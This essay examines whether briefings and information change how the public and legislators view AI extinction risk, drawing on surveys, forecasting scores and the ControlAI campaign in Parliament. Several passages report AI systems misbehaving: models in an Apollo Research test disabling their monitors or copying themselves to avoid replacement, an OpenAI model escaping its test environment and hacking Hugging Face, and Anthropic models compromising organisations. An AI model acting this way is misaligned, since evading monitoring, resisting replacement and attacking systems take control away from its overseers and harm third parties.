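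The project shows that people can understand the argument for extinction risk and still reject it, though it cannot show how common such disagreement is, because the institute chose these people for disagreeing. The sceptics also said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds more than theory could. Information may therefore still matter to them if it comes from something AI has done.

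### The information-deficit model

Researchers in science communication have debated a similar question since the 1980s. The information-deficit model assumes that people doubt or fear science because they know too little about it, and that teaching them the facts will bring their views closer to scientists'. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found only a weak link between knowing more about science and viewing it favourably.

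Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of 1,540 Americans and asked how worried they were about climate change. If a lack of information explained why some people worried less, the highest scorers should have worried most. They did not, and they were also the most divided. High scorers worried more than low scorers among people with egalitarian values, but less among people with individualist values. Kahan argued that people use their reasoning skills to defend what their group believes.

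Correcting a fact often changes people's belief about that fact but little else. In a 2024 experiment in 27 countries, researchers told people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of that agreement improved considerably and their worry about climate change rose slightly, but their support for public action did not measurably increase. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) found that parents who read that the measles vaccine does not cause autism became less likely to believe that it does, but the parents most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate.

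Later experiments suggest that critics of the model can overstate their case. In the research behind *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system that argued against it. In one version, their belief fell by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, its effect was about seven points smaller than usual. Halving the length of its replies made no clear difference. Facts can evidently change minds, at least when a belief depends on claims that evidence can refute. Disagreement about extinction risk is harder to resolve this way, because part of it is about the future.

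AI also differs from climate change in that the American parties have not yet taken clear sides on it, so voters may accept facts about AI more readily now than they will once they associate those facts with one party.

### What happens when people read about AI risk

In experiments, reading a short text about AI usually changes people's beliefs a little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

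Hoes and Gilardi also tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect did not reappear in the third. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The complaint therefore seems wrong about the public, but legislators have less time to spend on AI and might still neglect one risk when they focus on another.

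AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a less formal test in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment, showed them one of several arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 points. In an earlier round of 40 people, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

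The survey included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it among the most compelling, so their ratings are poor evidence that they were weighing the arguments. The argument based on expert opinion raised estimates least. It mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, but the average participant had started at 24 percent, so some people may have moved towards the lower number.

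Telling people that AI will arrive soon does not seem to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing one's job, perhaps because it seemed more believable. None of the forecasts much changed support for retraining or a universal basic income. The survey took place in March 2024, before AI could do much of what it does now, and it concerned jobs rather than extinction.

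Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people whether they changed their minds. In the pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent said they had become more concerned. People who are asked whether a warning they just read worried them can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The before-and-after questions that AI Impacts used are more reliable, and in its main round only a fifth of people gave a higher answer afterwards.

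*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. This supports the disagreement view's claim about priorities, but the test doesn't show whether people doubt the danger or find it too remote to act on.

### Warnings that sound like advertising, or like empire

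People may also reject a warning because of who gives it. Dean Ball has pointed out that in global policy circles, talk of AGI can be heard as an American imperial idea. He has since become OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures, according to Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. If an official from a poorer country hears that a few American companies are about to build machines that will decide everyone's future, and that for safety's sake few others should be allowed to build them, she may reasonably suspect that such rules would preserve America's lead.

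*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a stronger version of this objection. It argues that when wealthy countries focus on existential risk, they attract investment to the digital economy and neglect people who are already suffering. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem before today's chatbots existed. It accepts that governments should not ignore existential risk, but disputes that it should come first.

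One reply is that the concern is no longer only American. The African Union and South Korea's AI Safety Institute both raised loss of control in their submissions to the United Nations, and Chinese professors signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* has a contributor from a university in Kenya. Another reply is that a system nobody can control would endanger countries that had no part in building it, which gives them a reason to demand a say. Neither reply shows that a particular treaty would be fair, and a government could agree that the risk is real but still refuse a treaty that froze its industry.

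Warnings from company heads raise a different suspicion, that saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and so appeals to investors. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, argues that people who proclaimed that AGI was near gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival.

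*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the timing. ChatGPT attracted investment and attention, and its success then made more people worry about where it might lead. Some people who give the warning, such as Yoshua Bengio, have no product to sell. Company heads do benefit when people believe that AI is powerful, but they gain little from saying that they may be unable to control it, since that invites regulation. The suspicion is a good reason to give company heads' statements less weight, but not to ignore scientists who say the same thing or an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

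### Who has been right so far?

The public and the sceptics have been less accurate than the companies about how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

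| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
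| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in this result. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he counted his own mistakes, and in his two clear misses he had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

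Experts have also made the opposite mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a piece on a conservative opinion site, uses this failed prediction to argue against regulating AI. Hinton now says he was much too early. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Because he misjudged what radiologists do and how hospitals would respond, his mistake is a reason to doubt forecasts about jobs, but it is little evidence about how capable AI will become.

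In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel results, published in June 2026, the median dates for AGI, assuming it comes this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform professionals across occupations and to cost no more than five times as much as they do. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that this would happen by 2039. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests may also expect AGI too late, but Hinton's experience suggests that the last few tasks in each occupation could take longer than test scores imply.

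The panel also answered in April and May, before some of the year's largest advances, and some of its members were already changing their minds. The institute asked in both 2025 and 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an eight. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. People who follow AI closely seem to have responded to the news more than others, which slightly favours the view that the gap is a lack of information.

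### Why accurate forecasts do not settle the question of extinction

Predicting AI's abilities well does not make someone right about extinction, which depends on more than ability. Todd's scoring is relevant only to the first of four points on which participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

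The same news can also leave two reasonable people further apart. Suppose fast progress is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, anyone who sees fast progress should double the odds they give to catastrophe. A sceptic at 0.12 percent moves to 0.24 percent, while a concerned person at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 points to about 33.

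The collaboration's participants searched for events by 2030 that would do more to bring the two groups together. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as avoiding shutdown, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

Readers of the results on the EA Forum disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance meant. One suggested that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting that things will continue as before. Another replied that this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record was a strong sign that it was wrong too. Todd's results weaken that reply a little, since superforecasters have turned out to be worse than experts at predicting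 AI progress. But the superforecasters were sceptical mainly about what powerful AI would do, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

### Accepting fast progress without the conclusion

Some well-informed people expect rapid progress and still reject much of what AI-focused EAs conclude from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, a drug that AI discovers quickly still needs clinical trials.

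Kapoor and two colleagues place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and the other wants to protect existing institutions from change. The three put many AI company heads in the first group, along with critics whose main plan is to slow AI down. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that it can withstand AI-related harm that isn't prevented. They regard aligning AI as only one of several defences. Two of the three had already argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people should think of AI as something like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate species.

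They also doubt that success on tests shows AI can do research unaided. AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, so this part of their position could change soon.

An EA who fears loss of control could reply that institutions only slow down uses of AI that need their permission. A hospital can refuse to adopt an AI system, but an OpenAI model escaped its test environment without anyone having to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this is why resilience matters, since well-defended networks would limit what an escaped system could do. The two sides disagree about how much damage a capable system could do before people stopped it. Both know the facts about current models, so more information about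 them would not resolve the disagreement.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could measure how much of the gap between the public and effective altruists comes from missing information and how much from real disagreement. Researchers would recruit several thousand adults at random and quiz them on facts such as which statements AI company heads have signed, how developers build chatbots and what the best models have done. They would then ask participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how high a priority preventing one should be. A randomly chosen half would spend 20 minutes on the facts and the best arguments from both sides, while the other half read about something unrelated. A month later, a survey that did not mention the experiment would repeat the questions.

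If the gap comes from a lack of information, the informed group's estimates should rise and still be higher a month later, and the people who did worst on the first quiz should change their estimates most. If it is a real disagreement, quiz scores should improve while estimates and priorities stay the same.

The share of the gap that information closes would be:

(informed group − control group) ÷ (insiders − control group)

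Suppose the control group's average estimate is 5 percent, the informed group's is 9 percent and the insiders' is 25 percent. Information would then have closed 4 of the 20 points, or a fifth of the gap. If only half of the informed group learned anything and the rest did not change their estimates, those who learned moved by eight points, or two-fifths of the gap, so most of it would remain even among people who knew the facts.

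To measure distrust, the researchers could attribute the same text to a company head for some readers, to an independent scientist for others, and to an African or Asian government for the rest. If only the company head's version failed to persuade, the problem would be distrust of the source. They should also give insiders the same 20 minutes with the sceptics' best arguments, which insiders may never have heard. Some of the gap might close because insiders change their minds.

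## What happens when legislators are briefed on AI risk?

A briefing gives a legislator roughly what the experiment above would give its participants, and advocates have held hundreds of briefings since 2023. None of the advocates chose legislators at random or followed a comparison group, so the evidence is mostly their own counts and recollections.

### Akash Wasil's meetings in 2023

In the spring of 2023, Akash Wasil was helping the Center for AI Safety respond to a government consultation on how to hold AI developers accountable. He wanted to know how Congress would react to ideas such as a new body to oversee the most capable AI systems. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written conversation by hath and Wasil, who uses the name Orpheus, describes what he did next.

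He began by consulting 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had did not discuss AI risk with them. Most thought such meetings were important and neglected but were unsure how to go about them. Several encouraged him, but one prominent person explicitly told him not to go. Wasil does not give that person's reasons, but he often heard people worry that clumsy or alarmist newcomers would damage the work of people already in Washington. The center approved his trip.

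Wasil emailed technology staff in many offices, and in May and June he held 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with junior and mid-level aides. Most had no firm view, though he had expected some to dismiss extinction as science fiction, and they were eager to ask basic questions, such as how many companies build the most advanced models. Often they seemed concerned about extinction but were just glad that somebody else was working on it.

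About a tenth of the offices said their member was considering legislation on AI. Wasil judged that about four aides cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, which is 6 to 8 percent of the number of meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding such allies.

Wasil warns that aides are polite to visitors and would not have told him if he was wasting their time. He also rarely made superintelligence or loss of control his main subject, and says he would emphasise them more if he held the meetings again. His meetings are therefore weak evidence of how aides react to a blunt warning about superintelligence. They are better evidence that an outsider could get meetings with aides, which few of his advisers had tried to do.

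### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience founded the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In a spring 2025 appeal for money to keep it open, its director, Green-Lowe, reported that a staff averaging about six people had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. They met with most of the aides who handled AI about once a quarter, so the meetings involved far fewer than 406 people. Many of the aides had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe.

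The center gave Congress a complete draft law under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small government office could block a release if an audit was inadequate. Three congressional offices also accepted the center's edits to their own bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress. He says naming the congressional offices would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

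The center endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, after he pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe says the letter echoed the center's questionnaire for candidates.

Green-Lowe concedes that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because offices find it easier to humour the group than to offend it. He therefore gives more weight to repeated meetings with senior aides and to offices' requests for advice. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the center submitted 15.

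The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of funding and laid off most of its staff. Restarting would have cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months. Funders can turn down an effective group for many reasons, so the closure is poor evidence that the meetings failed. But aides change jobs often, and what they learned from quarterly visits probably fades once the visits stop.

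### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began emailing British legislators in December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its 9 to 15 staff worked on the campaign. They sent reminders to legislators who didn't reply, offered a 45-minute briefing, and afterwards asked whether a colleague might be interested. García Martínez, who led many of the briefings, found that more strangers accepted than she had expected and that nobody was angry about the reminders.

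ControlAI then asked each legislator to sign a four-sentence statement. The first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI, and the third says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The fourth says Britain can secure AI's benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

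The statement mentions extinction only by noting, accurately, that other people have warned about it. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligence would threaten security and that Britain should regulate. Labour had promised such regulation in the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signed was asking her own government to keep that promise.

One in three of the legislators García Martínez had met by mid-May 2025 agreed to sign, though advisers had told ControlAI that legislators would never support such strong wording. She trusts this figure more than any praise she received, because parliamentarians, like congressional aides, rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was pointless.

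By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the EA Forum. Of these, 93 were in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then.

Dividing 125 by 160 gives 78 percent, but this overstates how often a briefing persuades someone, because many signatories signed without one. ControlAI reports a rate of 48.5 percent. It counts only legislators who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began, and leaves out those who signed by email or before the briefing started. If all 160 meetings were with new people, about 78 legislators signed after a briefing:

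0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

The other 47 or so signed some other way. The evaluation attributes 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents.

Leaving these people out is reasonable, because a briefing cannot have persuaded someone who had already signed. But the rate also leaves out a much larger group, the legislators who ignored or declined ControlAI's invitation. It estimates how often legislators who accept a briefing go on to sign, and is a poor guide to how many of the others would sign if briefed.

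The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may have happened because ControlAI's staff became better at briefing, or because the news made legislators easier to persuade. García Martínez's earlier figure also covered only her own meetings, and she may have counted differently.

### What signatories did next

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk from AI and the other on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have had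 to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills.

A minister could have used the power only if an AI system had helped compromise important networks and this created a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life. The government would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

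The amendment was one of many that MPs debated on 16 June, but they never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the day lists three votes, all on other proposals, and all three proposals were defeated. The bill then passed without the shutdown power. Few members therefore had to say publicly whether they supported that power.

In September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

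Signing this letter was a bigger commitment than signing ControlAI's original statement, because the letter supports a ban that the government opposes. The government said the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first main debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's support. The article also reports that the government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

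In October the government proposed its own amendment to the cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what is probably the same amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. If it is the same one, the government proposed part of what Sobel's supporters wanted, the ability to intervene, but not a ban on superintelligence.

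It is hard to tell how much of this was due to ControlAI, because the summer's news might have made any government want more power over AI companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations. Ministers also hear far more from the industry than from ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI.

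### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since used its method in Canada, where one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, as did Connor Leahy of ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Nearly all the witnesses Miotti names already wanted strict limits on advanced AI. The hearings show that Canadian legislators were willing to listen, but his list doesn't show how they would weigh these witnesses against sceptics.

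In the United States, ControlAI's staff, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices, roughly a sixth of the 535 in Congress, over about nine months. ControlAI also says it has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. It asks Congress for a global ban on superintelligence but, unlike in Britain, doesn't report how many members have signed up. Offices can hear a briefing without putting anything in writing, so the American figures measure how much ControlAI has done more than how it has influenced Congress.

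### How the campaign compares with others

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI recruited legislators as fast or nearly as fast as the quickest of them, with fewer staff and fewer advantages. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

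| Campaign | Supporters gained | Time | Staff working on legislators | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 legislators | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a specific bill |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
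| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signed open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Made a voting pledge |
| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined parliamentary groups |
| Friends of the Earth (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

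ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45. Friends of the Earth gained about 118, all of them MPs. MPs have the most say over national law, and ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour disappears when only they are counted. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour gained MPs at the same rate, reaching 192 in five and a half years, and the People's Pledge gained 87 in one year.

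The evaluation's best argument is that ControlAI campaigned on a less familiar subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge did. Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and 61 percent of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched. Before ControlAI's campaign, Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This makes ControlAI's total more impressive, although nobody can say by how much.

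It also matters how much a signature commits a legislator to. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour asks legislators to support a bill with specific duties. Friends of the Earth asked legislators only to sign a motion, which lgonza and the co-author call a low commitment, but its campaign ended in a climate law three and a half years later. The People's Pledge contributed to a referendum, which they acknowledge was a much bigger success than anything ControlAI had achieved.

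### What does a signature prove?

In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour accused the AI safety community of timidity, and his main evidence was that 112 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. In the most detailed reply, a commenter on his post counted only 35 MPs among them, or 5.4 percent of the Commons. The rest were peers or members of the devolved legislatures, who have much less power over national law.

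The commenter also picked five of the 35 MPs at random and searched online for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. A motion that MPs could sign that month had 33 signatures, almost as many as ControlAI's statement. The commenter concluded that plenty of MPs dislike AI, and that collecting 35 signatures from them is neither very difficult nor very influential.

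Five MPs are too few to say much about the other 30. If one in five had spoken about superintelligence, the true share among all signatories could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. A quick search will also miss private letters and conversations with ministers. But the result is a reason to doubt that most signatories went on to champion the issue. Only about 7 percent of MPs had signed by May. At 35 new MPs a year, ControlAI would need about eight more years to reach a majority of the Commons, and the MPs who are easiest to persuade have probably signed already.

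Alfour answered that he had never offered the signatures as a measure of ControlAI's effectiveness, only as proof that the experts who had advised against mentioning extinction were wrong. He also pointed to the 150 briefings and the two Lords debates. The commenter replied that Alfour had also claimed ControlAI's approach worked better than the quieter work of other organisations. That claim, the commenter said, needed evidence that legislators now treated AI takeover as one of their main issues.

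Alfour is right that a hundred signatures disprove a prediction that no politician will sign, even without a control group. His broader claim is still unsupported, even by the comparison with eight campaigns. That comparison is between ControlAI and other groups that recruited supporters, none of which was doing the AI policy research, technical work or quiet lobbying that Alfour criticises.

Alfour told the commenter who had contrasted signatures with costly laws that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder than the last. The amendment, the bill and the September letter followed that plan and are better evidence for his method than the signatures were. The harder steps, a recorded vote or a law, have not happened.

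### Who accepts a meeting

People who accept a briefing probably already care more about AI than those who ignore the email, so they are more likely to sign (a selection effect).

ControlAI has no data on the MPs it has not met, so its reported results are consistent with very different levels of support across the Commons. Suppose that 90 of the 650 MPs accept a briefing and 48.5 percent of them, or about 44, sign. If the other 560 would sign at the same rate once briefed, the total would be 315, nearly a majority. If only 10 percent of them would sign, the total would be 100, or 15 percent of the House.

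Selection complicates even the best cases, such as Sobel's. He has raised AI repeatedly, and in a debate in early June he said that two kinds of national emergency most needed long-term planning, those involving AI and data centres and those involving climate and nature (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). But he also told the Commons that he has a degree in information systems (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), so he might have taken up AI without ControlAI. His bill would probably have been less ambitious, though, since ControlAI wrote the one he introduced.

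The other problem is that there was no control group, so nobody knows what the same legislators would have done without a briefing. This hardly matters for the signatures, because almost no legislator had signed anything similar before, but it matters a great deal for beliefs and later actions, especially in 2026. After the summer's escapes and an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill all humans, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister to urge the United Nations to intervene. The news alone could have prompted a letter like his, and some of ControlAI's supporters might have spoken up that month anyway.

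### Evidence of a lasting effect

A recorded vote would be the clearest test of whether signatories mean what they signed. If MPs had voted on the shutdown power in June, anyone could have compared signatories' votes with those of other MPs in their parties. The comparison would have to be within parties because British MPs usually vote as their leaders tell them to.

Legislators speak and question ministers more often than they vote, and the official record of Parliament is searchable. Researchers could count how often each legislator mentioned superintelligence or loss of control in the year before a briefing and the year after, and compare the change with that of legislators who were never briefed. The counts would also show whether signatories raised the subject once and then dropped it. Selection bias would remain, since legislators who accept a briefing may already be growing more interested.

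ControlAI could remove it by drawing lots. Suppose it listed 600 legislators it had not yet contacted, invited a random half of them now and left the others for a year. Say 15 percent of the invited half accept a briefing. A year later, 9 percent of the invited half have raised loss of control in their legislature, compared with 6 percent of the other half. The fair comparison is between the two whole halves, including everyone who ignored the invitation, because only chance decided who was in which. If the invitation affects only people who accept, the effect of a briefing on them is:

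(9% − 6%) ÷ 15% = 20 percentage points

Six hundred legislators would be too few, because with 300 in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in six. ControlAI could combine results from Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, where it now works. The delay would be a drawback for a group that thinks time is short, but with about three staff working on Parliament, it cannot brief everyone at once anyway.

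An average could still miss the most important effects. Wasil thought that about four aides accounted for most of the value of his trip, and one MP who sponsors a bill may matter more than 40 who sign a statement. For those few people, the most useful evidence would be what they had said about AI before the first meeting, including whether they had ever mentioned losing control of it.

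## What should legislators be told, by whom, and in what order?

Advocates usually get less than an hour with a legislator, who has often done no more with AI than ask a chatbot for help with a speech. García Martínez, who gives the most detailed public advice on using that time, warns briefers never to assume prior knowledge. Terms such as "AGI" or "frontier systems" tend to confuse people, so she replaces them with plain descriptions. She also avoids dense arguments, because legislators have to defend their position to colleagues and constituents in their own words and will not speak about something they cannot easily repeat.

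### A briefing that starts from nothing

García Martínez has no fixed script, but her advice suggests six steps, each of which meets a common misconception.

| Step | What listeners often believe |
|---|---|
| What the listener has used | AI is a chatbot that does small jobs badly |
| How developers make AI systems | Programmers write the behaviour and can delete the bad parts |
| What developers say they are building | If it were dangerous, the company's board would stop it |
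| Who has warned about it | Company heads exaggerate to attract investors |
| One test result | A system must be conscious or evil to scheme |
| One request | Nobody can control a technology like this anyway |

Suppose Ruth, an MP whose main interest is farming, once asked a chatbot to write a speech in her style. She was surprised by how good it was, but she still thinks of AI as a writing aid. Her experience is real, so the briefer should add to it rather than dispute it, for example by telling her that the best public models now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. But when Segerie showed someone a video of a robot that had amazed him, they complained that it was slow and clunky.

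The second step is to explain that AI is "grown, not built", a slogan García Martínez takes from other campaigners to convey that these systems learn their behaviour from data. The slogan exaggerates slightly, since developers choose the data and reward the answers they want. But no single line of code makes a system lie, so developers cannot fix the problem by deleting one. Ruth, like Denise, needs to know this before she hears about any danger.

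The briefer can then say that the companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything and act by themselves. Ruth may reply that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, as one parliamentarian told ControlAI. García Martínez advises briefers to ask questions until they find the belief behind an objection, and then to challenge it gently, in this case by asking whether boards always prevent harm. A briefer could add that a board that stops a project may lose customers to a rival. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. They would have less reason to ask for this together if each board could easily act alone.

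García Martínez raises extinction only after this. If she says "AI poses an extinction risk", the legislator asks how, and she has to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. So she hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Some legislators are surprised to find Bill Gates on the list. She tells them that she was surprised too, and wondered what was worrying these people.

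Some legislators reply that company heads are only hyping their products. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked losing shares worth millions of dollars by speaking out. These examples counter the charge of self-interest, but they don't show that the signatories are right. A fair briefer would add that many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at a few percent and some think it is close to zero.

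Her test result comes from an experiment published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave models a goal and let them find documents showing that their developers intended to replace them or had a different goal. Some models tried to switch off the software monitoring them or copy themselves to another computer. A model can do this without consciousness or malice. A chess program can set a trap without wishing to hurt its opponent, and a model can likewise work out that hiding its plan is the best way to reach its goal.

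The researchers wrote the documents themselves, and in many of the tests they told the model to pursue its goal above all else. Briefers should say so, because a legislator who first hears it from a company's lobbyist will trust the briefers less. Since July 2026, briefers have also been able to cite a real case, in which an OpenAI model escaped and hacked the website Hugging Face.

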